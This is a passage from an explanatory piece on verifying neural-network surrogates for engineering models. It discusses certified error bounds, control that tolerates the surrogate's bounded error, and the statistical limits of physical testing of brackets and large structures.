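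Contact problems, which arise in crashes and bolted joints, are harder. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (2026) derives guaranteed error bounds for a class of problems that includes them. In the tests without a known exact solution, the bounds were tight, but the networks' errors were larger than the solution itself, so the method correctly certified no useful accuracy.

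For a system that changes over time, an engineer can treat the surrogate's error as a disturbance no larger than the proven bound. A controller that can withstand any disturbance of that size is safe with the surrogate in place of the original model, even in real time. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) compute bounds for this purpose in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*.

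### Physical tests

Only a physical test compares the prediction with the real part. On the bracket, the strain gauges revealed the pin-load error, which no solver run, conformal interval or error bound could have found. A test can also expose mistakes nobody thought of, as long as they affect the tested part under the tested load.

The weakness is the small number of tests. If 25% of the brackets made to a drawing would exceed the allowable stress, a single tested bracket would pass three times out of four, and three would all pass 42% of the time. The company would need to test about 3,000 brackets without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that at most one in a thousand fails. Measuring the stress gives more information than counting passes, but the engineer then needs a model to extend the result to other loads and hole sizes, and that model has its own error.

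Tests also come late, because the company has to make the part first. It can test the one or two brackets that the surrogate selected, but not all 4,000 candidates. For large structures, even one test may be impractical. Sleipner's builders tested full-scale sections only after the platform had sunk.
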